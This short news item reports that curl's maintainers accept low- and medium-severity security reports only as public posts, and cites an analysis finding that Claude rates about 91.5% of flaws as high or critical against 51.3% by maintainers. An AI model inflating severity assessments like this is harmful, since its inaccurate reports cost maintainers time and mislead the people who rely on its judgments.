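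According to KIberblick, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts since 26 October 2026, because of an "avalanche" of reports. Handling a report in secret takes extra work, and a minor flaw is of little use to an attacker. The rule relies on reporters to rate flaws correctly before any maintainer has seen them. Claude tends to rate flaws too high, according to an analysis that KIberblick cites. It classed 91.5% of them as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. That error sends too many reports through the private channel, which takes up maintainers' time. A reporter who rates a serious flaw too low would publish it before a fix exists.
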